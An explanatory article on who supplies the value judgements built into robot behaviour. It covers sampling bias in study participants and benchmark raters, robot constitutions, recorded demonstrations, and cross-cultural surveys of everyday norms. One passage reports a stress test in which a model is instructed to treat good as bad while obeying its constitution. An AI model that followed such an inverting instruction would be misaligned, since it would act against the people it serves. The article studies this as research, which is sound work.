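# Whose values get built into robot behaviour: sampling bias, differences in social norms, and the limits of small pilots

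## Where do value judgements enter a robot, and who makes them?

Robots now work in homes, hospitals, schools and shops, among people who did not design them and often did not choose to have them there. A robot can complete its task correctly and still behave badly, for example by interrupting a conversation or passing on private information. Its makers therefore need a standard of acceptable conduct as well as one of correct operation. The standard of conduct comes from the people who label data, answer surveys, write rules or record demonstrations, and from those whose writing is used to train language models. Studying who these people are and how far others would share their judgements involves robotics, survey statistics, cross-cultural psychology and political philosophy.

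If a pipe bursts while the owner of a home robot is in the bathroom, the robot can go straight in, which protects the owner's safety, or knock first, which protects the owner's privacy. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, put this case to survey participants in China and the United States, some of whom read a version with a fire instead.

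Engineers can find out how fast the water is rising in such a case, whether the door is locked, and how many seconds a knock takes. Even if they knew all of this, and knew that knocking takes four seconds and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury, somebody would still have to decide whether that risk is worse than having a machine with a camera walk in on an undressed person. Li and colleagues describe the gap in terms of the reward function, the score that a robot's software tries to maximise. A robot that fetches a cup can earn its score when the cup arrives, but for conduct towards people there is usually no explicit reward and no measure of correctness. The programmers can't leave the matter open, because the robot will do something when the pipe bursts. If its software takes the quickest route to a person in danger, the programmers have decided that it should enter without knocking,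 even if they never discussed the question.

### Norms, raters and samples

A *value judgement* is a verdict that a robot's action is appropriate, acceptable, preferable or wrong. For example, someone who says a robot should have knocked before opening a door is making a value judgement, while someone who says it opened the door in two seconds is stating a fact about how it works.

Many value judgements rest on *social norms*. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a social norm as a rule of conduct that enough people in a community follow (prevalence) and enough demand that others follow (normative demand). Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference. Norms are also narrower than values such as fairness or dignity, which apply across many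 situations. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms participants named applied to a single scene.

Demand varies in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues represent it as a number attached to an action in a context: 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional, 1 for prescribed. They also describe a proposal to treat prevalence as a confidence interval around that number. A robot that faces two conflicting norms would then break the one whose violation is less serious. For the burst pipe, it would need to know how strongly people demand a knock at an occupied bathroom, and how strongly they demand that a helper not lose time. Somebody has to ask people for these figures, or infer them from what people have written or done, because the robot's sensors can't supply them. The figures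 therefore depend on which people are included. Agreement can also fall quickly. Across various everyday scenes, the prevalence of the eight leading norms ran from 94% down to 21%.

A *rater*, or annotator, is a person whose labels, ratings or choices developers use to train or test a system. The *target population* is everyone whose judgements the system is meant to reflect. For a home robot, that includes the buyer, children, guests, a visiting carer and a plumber. *Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between the people who were asked and the target population. Suppose that 60% of the target population would want the robot to knock, but only 40% of the people a company can easily recruit would. A larger survey of these recruits would reduce the chance error around the 40% figure, but not the 20-point difference between the recruits and the target population.

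Research on human behaviour has a well-known sampling bias towards participants from Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, gave the bias its usual name. The paper reports a count of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. It also argues that these participants are often unusual. In comparisons between societies on visual perception, fairness in economic games, moral reasoning and other topics, WEIRD participants were frequently at one end of the range. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, strongly affected American undergraduates but hardly affected San foragers of the Kalahari. Some judgements may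 vary very little between societies, but a designer who has asked only WEIRD participants about the bathroom door does not know whether this is one of them.

### Five points of entry

Where value judgements enter depends on how the robot works. Writing for Google DeepMind in July, Parada (2026) said in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still run pre-programmed sequences or have a human at the controls. In those robots, the programmer or operator supplies the judgement directly. Newer designs put a general model between that person and the robot. A vision-language model takes images and text as input, and a robot can use it to interpret a scene and choose the next step. A vision-language-action model also produces the movements. In November, Parada (2026) announced DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In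 a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needs. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), one model kept track of the workflow while another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

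General-purpose language models can now also drive robots. They hold first and second place in the robot-control index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every architecture designed for the purpose. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, although no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Even this test of skill contains small value judgements, because someone at the firm had to decide how much mess is acceptable in each task. A robot passes the coffee task if it spills at most 5% of the water and the plant-watering task if it spills at most 20%.

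In 2019 Malle and colleagues still listed recognising the social context among the things artificial agents could not do. Models that can describe a wet floor and a closed bathroom door have removed much of that obstacle. But recognising the context is not enough to determine what the people concerned would want done. Their judgements about that, or someone else's, reach the robot by the following routes.

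#### Text and images

Developers first train a vision-language model on very large quantities of text and captioned images, much of it from the web. Almost none of the people who wrote and posted this material were thinking about robots, yet what they wrote about doors, privacy and emergencies affects which action the model presents as normal. People who write little online, or write in languages that the collection barely covers, have little influence on the model.

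*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much judgement a model already holds at this stage. It introduces a benchmark named ASIMOV, in which a model is typically given a scene and an instruction and must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. Without any written rules, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time, where guessing would give about half. So most of what the labellers wanted was already in the model before it was given any rules. The figure doesn't show how much of this came from the original training text and how much from later tuning, in which raters take part.

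#### Ratings and preference comparisons

Here developers do ask people to judge particular actions. A rater marks an action as desirable or undesirable, or picks the better of two possible responses. Developers usually use these answers to train a reward model, which scores any action, including ones no rater saw, and then adjust the main model to favour actions that score highly. Other methods skip the reward model and tune the main model directly on the comparisons. Either way, a rater who prefers that the robot knock in one bathroom scenario slightly shifts how it behaves at many other doors. Sermanet and colleagues point to uses of such methods in autonomous driving and robot manipulation.

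The same few answers can also become the standard for measuring models. ASIMOV contains nearly three million instructions, of which 1,140 have human labels, all in the test set. Because people differ about what is desirable, Sermanet and colleagues chose the preferred label by vote. A vote gives one answer whether the voters were unanimous or nearly split, and a model's "alignment" is its rate of agreement with that answer. The researchers write that voting "needs to represent the appropriate target audience", but they left collecting labels from many places and groups outside the scope of their work, as a task that each organisation deploying a robot would probably have to take on.

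Some of ASIMOV's questions are based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, so the household dangers they describe include a riding lawnmower on a steep slope and a mandoline slicer without its guard.

#### Written rules

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place before each request to the model. The model judges whether an instruction violates the list, and the robot can then decline to carry it out. Mostly, a small number of people have written such rules. Sermanet and colleagues tested Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and a version of the Hippocratic Oath, among others, alongside rules that Gemini generated from pictures of homes and offices. Another set was drawn from science fiction, so novelists and screenwriters indirectly influenced it. The researchers want people to review and edit any generated list before a robot uses it.

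Written rules do not resolve the bathroom problem. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot always to prioritise the safety and well-being of humans, to respect the privacy of others, and to obtain consent before performing any action. Read literally, the safety rule would have the robot enter, while the consent rule would keep it outside until the owner answers. Another generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would have stopped the robot from opening the door. Sermanet and colleagues call this a severe limitation, but add that some healthcare establishments might want such a rule.

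Somebody's understanding of the words has to fill the gaps, and an experiment in the same work gives a rough measure of whose. The researchers instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. Agreement with the human labels fell from 88.8% to 61.3% with a two-line constitution built around the idea of a good person, but only from 87.7% to 80.9% with a constitution of 128 rules. A short constitution therefore leaves most of the judging to what the model learned earlier from writers and raters, while a long one shifts it towards the people who drafted or approved the rules. However, the long constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, and few owners are likely to read that much before using the robot.

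Written principles can also take the place of raters. In constitutional AI, a language model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers train on the results instead of asking people to compare answers. This is cheaper and easier to inspect, but the views of the people who drafted the principles replace those of a larger pool of raters.

#### Recorded demonstrations

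To teach a robot to move, developers record people doing the task. A worker either steers the robot by remote control or does the chore by hand with a camera strapped to the head. The everyday scenes behind ASIMOV's pictures came from robots and from human operators with such cameras. The model learns to reproduce the workers' manner as well as their grip and path, including how close to pass behind a chair, how hard to push a door and whether to pause at the threshold. In these details the workers follow their own habits or their employer's instructions, even if nobody has asked them for a value judgement.

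Demonstrations convey norms less well than the other routes do, for reasons that Malle and colleagues set out. A person who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could record. If demonstrators never walk in on someone in the bathroom, a model trained on footage of them cannot tell whether the act is forbidden or just never came up. What people visibly do is ambiguous too. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. There are clues, since people would rather not wait and others scold a queue-jumper, but a recording of successful chores will contain few scoldings. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not produce a robot competent in norms. They would start it off with a package of norms for its role and community and let it learn from there, which leaves much of the value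 judgement to whoever puts the package together.

#### User studies

Finally, engineers take some settings from experiments and surveys in human-robot interaction research, which studies how people respond to robots. Approach distance is the standard example. A robot drives towards a participant, who signals when it has come close enough, and engineers program the navigation software with the distance that most participants find comfortable. They could set speed, loudness and the number of seconds a robot waits after knocking in the same way. The participants are whoever the researchers could get into the laboratory or reach through an online panel.

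Researchers make their own value judgements when they write the questions. Li and colleagues used a list of ten norms from earlier literature, including safety, privacy, honesty and loyalty to the owner, and did not present it as complete. Their participants rated each option on a scale from 1 to 7. In the bathroom case, the options were to barge in or to knock before entering. Both end with the robot in the room, so a participant who wanted it to stay outside, shut off the water and call through the door had no way to say so. Researchers' views can also shape how a robot's behaviour is measured. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* includes a survey that asked researchers what would make a good benchmark of a robot's conformity to social norms.

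That community is itself narrow. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications from 2006 to 2023 on values and social robots in healthcare, education and the home. The concerns it found included a robot's constant presence in private spaces and its intrusion on bystanders who never consented to it, both of which are relevant to the bathroom door. All 43 publications were written by researchers working in North America or Western Europe, and the people they studied came from mostly the same countries, with a few additions such as Brazil.

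## Who supplies the judgements today?

Research on values and social robots comes from a small group of countries, as does robot research in general. In *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 827 studies in 749 papers from the main human-robot interaction conference, covering 2006 to 2022, and recorded who had taken part. Engineers take settings such as approach distance from this research.

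### Participants in robot studies

Only 259 of the 827 studies named the country where they took place. Some ran in several countries, so there were 272 locations across 31 countries. The United States had 112, Japan 42 and Germany 18. About three quarters of the locations were in Western countries, and only six were in countries that are not high-income.

Even fewer studies gave the participants' nationalities. In the 68 that gave numbers, 6,363 of 9,977 participants were American. Seaborn and colleagues compare each country's share of participants with its share of the world's population:

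ψ = (participants from the country ÷ all participants) ÷ (population of the country ÷ population of the world)

A ratio of 1 means that a country supplies as many participants as its population would predict. Americans were 64% of the participants but about 4% of the world's population, so their ratio is close to 15. India's is 0.1 and China's is 0.12. The ratios for small countries are unreliable. Ireland has the highest, almost 34, but it is based on only 213 people, and a single large study could have supplied most of them.

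The participants were also unrepresentative of their own countries. Of the 270 studies in which education was clear, 239 had participants with higher education and 21 included people with little schooling. At least 50 studies drew on engineering or computer science students, researchers, or others with a technical background. Of the studies that gave a mean age, 134 had a mean of 24 or below, and 19 had older adults. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal, at 15,523 and 14,310. Only three studies recorded anything about participants' religion or spirituality, and only two recorded anything about their politics, although both could affect what a person thinks a robot should do.

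It is hard to establish how often studies left age and gender unreported. Seaborn and colleagues write in their text that 787 studies reported age and the same number reported gender, but their summary table lists 349 for age and 503 for gender.

The gap for disability is large by any measure. Only 150 studies mentioned it, and 39 directly described participants' disabilities. Thirteen deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence, and many others set tasks that took sight, hearing or walking for granted. Even a very precise measurement of how many seconds people want a robot to wait after knocking on a bathroom door would be useless for a deaf owner who can't hear the knock.

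Lack of space probably explains some of the missing information. Only 24% of papers of up to four pages gave a location or nationality, compared with 40% of longer ones. Seaborn and colleagues also point out that a group may have taken part even if no paper reported it. More than two thirds of the studies gave no location, so the real mix of countries could be wider or narrower than the known one.

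The review stops in 2022. Its findings seem to hold for a more recent and much smaller set of studies, in which people met social robots through virtual or augmented reality. In *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026) found 33 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and described the samples as mostly Western, young and male.

Universities are still the easiest place to find participants. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an experiment on robot failures, recruited its 54 participants through the University of Melbourne's recruitment platform. Most were students or staff, and none was over 39. For *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), researchers put up fliers on campus at Northeastern University in the United States. The 36 participants in the analysis had a mean age under 23, and all rated their experience with computers at 7 out of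 7.

Recruiting outside universities widens the range of ages more than the range of countries. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) used an online survey and an experiment in a museum. The survey included people in their seventies and the experiment included people in their late sixties, but more than 80% of participants in each came from European countries. Online panels also have gaps. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) was meant to compare demographic groups, and recruited 1,027 people through Prolific, all with English as their first language. Four were from Asia and 19 from South America, and the study left both groups out of its analysis because they were too small.

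### Raters behind the benchmarks

Study participants affect a robot only if an engineer uses the results. Benchmark raters have a more direct influence, because every model tested on the benchmark is scored against their answers. Four datasets on robot conduct show where these raters come from.

MANNERS-DB, the oldest of these datasets, comes from *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022). It has 1,000 generated scenes of a living room with various arrangements of adults, children and animals. Raters scored how appropriate it would be for a robot to vacuum, carry hot food, start a conversation and so on. For *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) used video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, and asked raters what the wearer should do next. In ASIMOV, from Sermanet and colleagues, the question is whether an instruction to a robot is undesirable.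 For *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) showed raters pictures from a robot's point of view and asked whether a proposed action was proper. They also had raters choose suitable places or paths in a picture.

| Dataset | Who judged | Human judgements | How they became labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB (Tjomsland and colleagues) | English speakers on a crowdsourcing platform | 15 sets of ratings per scene, on a scale from 1 to 5 | The researchers kept each rating and trained a model to predict a score and its uncertainty |
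| EgoNormia (Rezaei and colleagues) | 90 people on Prolific, all in the United States | 3,095 annotations | Two raters had to agree; the researchers settled or rejected the other cases |
| ASIMOV (Sermanet and colleagues) | Human voters | Labels for 1,140 of 2.94 million instructions | Vote |
| RobotEQ (Fang and colleagues) | Seven annotators, recruited at undergraduate or master's level | More than 22,000 annotations | Majority of three raters |

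Tjomsland and colleagues describe the raters of MANNERS-DB as "a varied group of English speakers". To catch careless raters, the researchers asked whether there was a child or an animal in the picture, and had raters explain their scores in their own words. These checks show that a person looked at the scene, but not which households the person had in mind. All the scenes take place in the same living room, which the researchers took from a ready-made software package.

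EgoNormia's raters went through a stricter selection. Rezaei and colleagues screened 350 people and admitted a third of them. Candidates had to follow instructions, understand the terminology and show that they could identify the best action. That last requirement meant that the researchers' own view of good conduct helped decide who became a rater. Raters earned about $19 an hour, and 58% were White. The videos came from Ego4D, a public collection that covers many activities and cultures, so people in the United States decided what would have been proper for people elsewhere. Rezaei and colleagues warn that norms differ between cultures and that the dataset describes norms rather than prescribing them.

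ASIMOV relies mainly on a machine's judgements and adds relatively few human ones. Even among the instructions for evaluating models, only about half have human labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the situations and paired them with actions that it considered desirable or undesirable. For the questions about injuries, it worked from 338,265 cases that US emergency departments recorded in 2023. The hospitals are a stratified sample, chosen from different groups of hospitals to represent the whole country. This sample reflects American injuries much better than a convenience sample would, but it will rarely include the dangers faced by a family that cooks over charcoal.

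Language models also wrote the questions for the other recent datasets. For EgoNormia, GPT-4o proposed the possible actions, and raters who disliked all of them could write their own. For RobotEQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenes. A model then suggested actions for each scene, labelling half of them proper and half improper. Fang and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the actions before showing them to raters, so the raters could not simply copy the labels. But these raters, like the participants in the bathroom survey, could not propose actions of their own.

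Models have begun to check the answers as well. *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), a benchmark on hazards around robots, started with 1,697 annotated examples. Human experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them and agreed that 91% were correct. Experts then re-examined only the remaining 9%. RobotValues, another robot benchmark, uses simulated stakeholders.

### Why agreement is not representativeness

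Researchers usually defend their labels by showing that the raters agreed. Inter-rater agreement is worth measuring, because labels that change with every rater are of little use for training or testing. However, it describes only the people in the rater pool. RobotEQ shows how easily it can be mistaken for evidence about people outside it.

Fang and colleagues recruited more than ten annotators at undergraduate or master's level, whom they describe as having solid backgrounds in AI. Experts vetted them for emotional intelligence and knowledge of social life. The candidates then attended a training session with worked examples of borderline cases and took a 20-item test. The researchers marked the test against the candidates' own majority answers, as adjusted by an expert, and kept the seven most reliable candidates by this standard. In the main round, three of the seven judged each action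 and the majority decided. Where agreement was low, experts could discard the action.

Suppose the target population is evenly divided over whether a robot should speak up when people around it are upset, and this affects 4 of the 20 test items. Of twelve candidates, seven would have the robot speak and five would have it keep quiet. If the expert agrees with the seven and nobody makes a careless mistake, the seven score 20 and the five score 16. If the researchers then keep the best seven, they exclude everyone who preferred silence. Before the test, two randomly chosen candidates would have agreed on a disputed item 47% of the time. The remaining candidates always agree, although the population is still evenly divided.

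These numbers are invented, and the real selection surely removed some people who were just inattentive, which a benchmark needs. But someone who wasn't paying attention gets the same test score as someone who grew up with different manners.

Fang and colleagues nevertheless treat the high agreement as proof of reliability and write that their procedure "ensures that the final labels reflect social consensus". Their results suggest less agreement, even within the selected group. On the computer-generated scenes, human answers matched the majority label about 93% of the time, but matched a randomly chosen rater's answer only 81% of the time. Some of the consensus therefore comes from majority voting, which hides this disagreement.

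Some of the labels are also easy to dispute. In one scene, a couple in a counselling room have fallen silent after a quarrel. GPT-5.5 judged that the robot should stay still. According to the labels, it could properly have offered to pour a visitor a drink or got ready to hand over a tissue. Fang and colleagues explain that the robot has to do something to break the embarrassment, but some counsellors would leave the silence alone. In another scene, a man is changing his clothes with the bedroom door open. GPT-5.5 hesitated to have the robot close the door. The researchers count this as overly cautious because they regard closing the door as a simple way to protect his privacy. Someone else might find it more private if the robot just went away. In both cases the model lost marks for disagreeing with a handful of people, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether it misunderstood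 the scene or had a different idea of good manners.

The scenes also include mosques, temples, churches and weddings, where conduct depends heavily on the community. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of annotators has little cultural diversity because they lacked funding. They write that the results "may reflect the decision boundaries of our annotators rather than generalizable social principles", which is the more accurate description of what they measured.

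Statistics of reliability need the same care. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, an earlier version of the MANNERS-DB paper, gave values of 0.885 and 0.851 for Cronbach's alpha and took them as a sign of good agreement. Alpha measures whether scores on several items rise and fall together, which need not mean that different people give the same score. In the later version, Tjomsland and colleagues added the intraclass correlation, which does compare raters. It comes in two forms, one for single raters and one for the average of a whole group. If r is the correlation for single raters and k is the number of raters, the value for the average is

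R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 15 raters and a weak r of 0.2, R is 3 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.79. So 15 people who agree only weakly can still produce a stable average. Another 15 people from the same source would give a similar average, but the formula doesn't show whether people from a different source would.

Human judges in *EmbodiSafety* agreed with each other 99% of the time, but they were deciding how to mark models' answers. People can apply the same marking standard consistently without considering whether the standard is right.

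Dropping disputed cases raises agreement further. EgoNormia lost about half of its candidate questions at the stage where two raters had to agree and the researchers sorted out the rest. This filter partly explains why humans scored 92% on the finished benchmark. Removing unclear norms makes sense when testing whether models understand clear ones. The resulting benchmark is less suitable as a guide for a home robot, which can't skip the situations that people disagree about.

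To find out whether labels are representative, researchers have to compare them with answers from people outside the pool. They could define the target population, draw a sample from it and ask those people the same questions. If the answers match, a small group of students may have been good enough for the purpose. High agreement among the students does not show that their labels are representative.

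### Developers

Developers decide what the questions are about before raters see them. After discussion within their team, Fang and colleagues sorted proper conduct into seven aspects: safety, privacy, personal space, cooperation, politeness, priority for people who need it, and sensitivity to feelings. The seven categories in EgoNormia overlap with most of these. Neither list has a category for religious observance, even though RobotEQ includes mosques and temples. A rater can still object to a robot that crosses a prayer room, but the objection will end up in a category such as politeness or personal space.

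Researchers, notably Laetitia Tanqueray and Stefan Larsson, now study the norms of developers. Published experiments also show many signs of such norms. Seaborn and colleagues describe one study whose researchers recruited at a women's college because "typically women are in charge of cleaning their houses". Other researchers tested a robot bartender and generalised to service robots, treating a bar that serves alcohol as a neutral setting. In 18 studies, Seaborn and colleagues found methods that relied on people everywhere understanding a situation or an expression in the same way. Some researchers were more careful. One team that studied an impolite robot had participants rate how rude its phrases were, instead of deciding this for them.

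A narrow range of participants would matter less if developers were a varied group, since they would notice more of each other's assumptions. In the virtual and augmented reality studies that Helgert and colleagues reviewed, the research teams were mostly Western, young and male, like the participants, and came largely from technical fields. A researcher and a participant with the same background may both miss a hidden assumption in a question, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

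Sometimes a single developer supplies the standard. In ASIMOV, Sermanet and colleagues list several short robot constitutions under the name of Pierre Sermanet, the paper's first author. They used some of these as starting points for Gemini to amend. This is harmless in an experiment that compares hundreds of constitutions, but a company that put such a text into a product would be applying one engineer's rules in other people's homes.

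### Workers who record demonstrations

The people who show robots how to move usually have a different role from raters and developers. In 2026, companies paid workers in India and China to film themselves doing tasks, or to perform tasks for a robot to learn from. These workers are hired to show how a job gets done, not to give opinions on good conduct. The recordings capture their manner, their grip and the order in which they do things, such as whether they clear the table before wiping it or take off their shoes before going in.

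Video of people's behaviour does not supply a judgement of it, because visible conduct is ambiguous, as Malle and colleagues pointed out. In India, many people consider it polite to hand things over with the right hand. A worker there who does so on camera might be following etiquette or might just be right-handed. A model can copy the gesture in either case, but it cannot learn from the footage whether using the left hand would be rude, clumsy or perfectly fine. The footage therefore gives no basis for deciding how hard the robot should try to avoid using its left hand when its right arm is holding something else.

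EgoNormia illustrates the difference between what people do and what is appropriate. Each clip stops before the next action. Rezaei and colleagues asked raters to choose the most appropriate action and only then showed them what the camera wearer did. Raters could not change their choice afterwards. If conduct on film were the same as proper conduct, the researchers could have taken the right answers from the next few seconds of video instead of collecting 3,095 annotations.

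A company that buys recordings judges them, for instance when it rejects a clip, but its criteria may have little to do with manners. If the instructions call for speed and a clear view of the hands, workers will leave out the pause at a door or the glance at another person, and the model will learn from people who were working for a camera. Whoever wrote the instructions has then influenced the robot's conduct as much as the workers have, possibly without thinking about conduct at all.

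Because of this workforce, the bias in robots is not always Western. Japan and South Korea were already well represented in the studies that Seaborn and colleagues reviewed. RobotEQ comes mainly from Chinese universities, led by Tongji University in Shanghai, and Fang and colleagues state that team members did the annotation. A robot in a Spanish care home could hand over a cup the way a worker in India does and decide when to interrupt a conversation by a standard from a Shanghai laboratory. Its makers would miss both influences if they checked only for too many American participants.

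## How much do people differ about the same behaviour, between countries and within them?

A robot whose behaviour mixed Indian habits with a Shanghai standard would do little harm in a Spanish care home if people in all three places judged the same conduct alike. The broadest evidence on whether people do so is about human conduct, not robot conduct. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) presents the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies from July 2023 to May 2024.

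### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations. The behaviours included eating, crying, flirting, arguing and using a mobile phone, and the situations included a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Eriksson and colleagues recoded the six points as −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so a negative average means that people disapprove overall. They treated a society's average for a combination, such as crying on a bus, as its norm. A typical average is based on ratings from about 54 people, but the number ranges from 1 to 217.

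The situation made far more difference than the society, and people in most places put the 150 combinations in much the same order. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) quotes Pontus Strimling, one of the lead authors, on "a deep and widespread commonality" in how people see right and wrong in everyday life.

However, the contrast depends partly on which combinations the survey listed. They range from shouting in anger at a funeral to talking in a public park, and almost anyone can tell which of these is acceptable. Such clear cases increase the variation between situations and leave societies little to disagree about. A robot also has to handle harder cases, such as the burst pipe, where two accepted norms conflict. The survey did not ask about such conflicts.

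Participants also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Most people everywhere would call kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, while reading a newspaper at the cinema seems to lack sense. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

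How vulgar a behaviour is hardly depends on the setting. The behaviour alone explains 91% of the variation in vulgarity, compared with 40% for inconsiderateness and 21% for lack of sense. A short list of forbidden acts could therefore keep a robot from being vulgar almost anywhere, but to be considerate it has to recognise its setting, such as a library or a party.

Societies agree on what is wrong with a behaviour but differ in how much weight they give it. Of the predictors the researchers tested, the best predictor of how permissive a society is overall was what they call individualistic morality, the priority people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. They measured it with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and accounted for 57%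 of the variation in overall permissiveness between societies.

Each additional point of individualistic morality was associated with a rating about 0.28 higher. Between Ethiopia and Sweden, that amounts to a difference of roughly 0.9 on a scale that spans five points. More individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but their extra tolerance was smaller for inconsiderate or odd behaviour. A company that moved a robot from Sweden to Ethiopia should therefore expect stricter judgements overall, especially of coarse behaviour, and a smaller change in how people judge a robot that gets in their way.

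The 57% was calculated from one average per society, so it leaves out disagreement among each society's members. In the model of individual ratings, the same predictor had a standardised coefficient of 0.13. Squaring this gives a rough estimate that the predictor explains under 2% of the variation, although that variation also includes the large differences between situations.

The participants were a convenience sample with a mean age of 27, and more than half were known to be students. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found that the students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample in 54 societies with enough students to compare. This is only partly reassuring, because students make up much of the full sample.

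#### Twenty years of change

Norms also change, so labels can go out of date. Between 2000 and 2003, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 12 of the same behaviours in the same ten situations. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in the 22 societies of the main comparison had become more permissive overall since then, but only by about 0.03 points.

Ratings of some behaviours changed much more than that. The rating for crying rose by 0.56, with increases in every society, and the rating for listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48. Ratings fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing, and both fell in more than four fifths of the societies. A robot trained on judgements from 2003 would still be right about most of these situations, but it would rate crying in public too low.

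One prediction was that people would mind vulgarity less as values became more individualistic, but judgements of behaviours that raise this concern became slightly stricter. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. With only two surveys, they also can't tell whether attitudes changed steadily or mostly in the last few years.

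### Household robots in China and the United States

People may judge robots by different standards than they judge each other. The bathroom survey by Li and colleagues asked about robots directly, in situations where norms conflict. It had 301 participants in the United States and 435 in China after the researchers removed careless and incomplete answers. Each participant read 15 scenarios and rated two or three possible actions in each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The published results cover six of the 15.

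In the hallway scenario, a robot that has learned to keep right meets a person walking towards it on the same side. It could follow the rule and stay where it is, or move out of the way. In another scenario, someone asks the robot what it thinks of an outfit, and it could answer honestly or tactfully.

| Action | United States, mean (SD) | China, mean (SD) | Variance associated with country | Overlap |
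|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom: barge in | 5.35 (1.86) | 4.56 (1.96) | 3.9% | 84% |
| Bathroom: knock first | 4.32 (2.00) | 4.79 (1.77) | 1.5% | 90% |
| Hallway: keep right | 2.65 (1.65) | 3.34 (1.62) | 4.1% | 83% |
| Hallway: move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 (1.54) | 4.64 (1.52) | 8.8% | 75% |
| Outfit: answer honestly | 5.40 (1.60) | 4.69 (1.53) | 4.8% | 82% |
| Outfit: answer tactfully | 3.94 (2.00) | 5.14 (1.57) | 10.0% | 73% |

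The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around the mean. Li and colleagues report the variance figures as partial eta squared, which in a simple comparison of two groups is the share of the total variation in ratings that is associated with group membership.

The overlap can be worked out from their means and standard deviations. Draw the ratings in each country as a bell curve with an area of 1. The overlap is the area that the curves have in common. If d is the difference between the means divided by the typical standard deviation within a country, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then for two curves of equal width

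overlap = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2)

For barging in, d is 0.79 ÷ 1.92, or 0.41, which gives an overlap of 84%. A randomly chosen American would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. All these figures are approximate because real ratings are whole numbers with a minimum and a maximum.

Every difference in the table was statistically significant. With more than 700 participants, this means the averages probably differ between the populations these participants resemble, but it is little guide to how far apart two individuals are. Some of the gap may also come from who took part, since the Chinese participants were almost ten years younger on average.

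#### When the preferred action changes

Even with so much overlap, the average American and the average Chinese participant would have programmed the bathroom robot differently. The Americans rated barging in about a point higher than knocking, but the Chinese participants slightly preferred knocking, by 0.23 points. The Chinese participants also favoured tact about the outfit, while the Americans favoured honesty.

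Both groups wanted the robot to give way in the hallway, and differed mainly in how strongly they felt about it. Both also wanted a robot ordering groceries to ask for missing information, such as a payment method, instead of looking it up in the purchase history.

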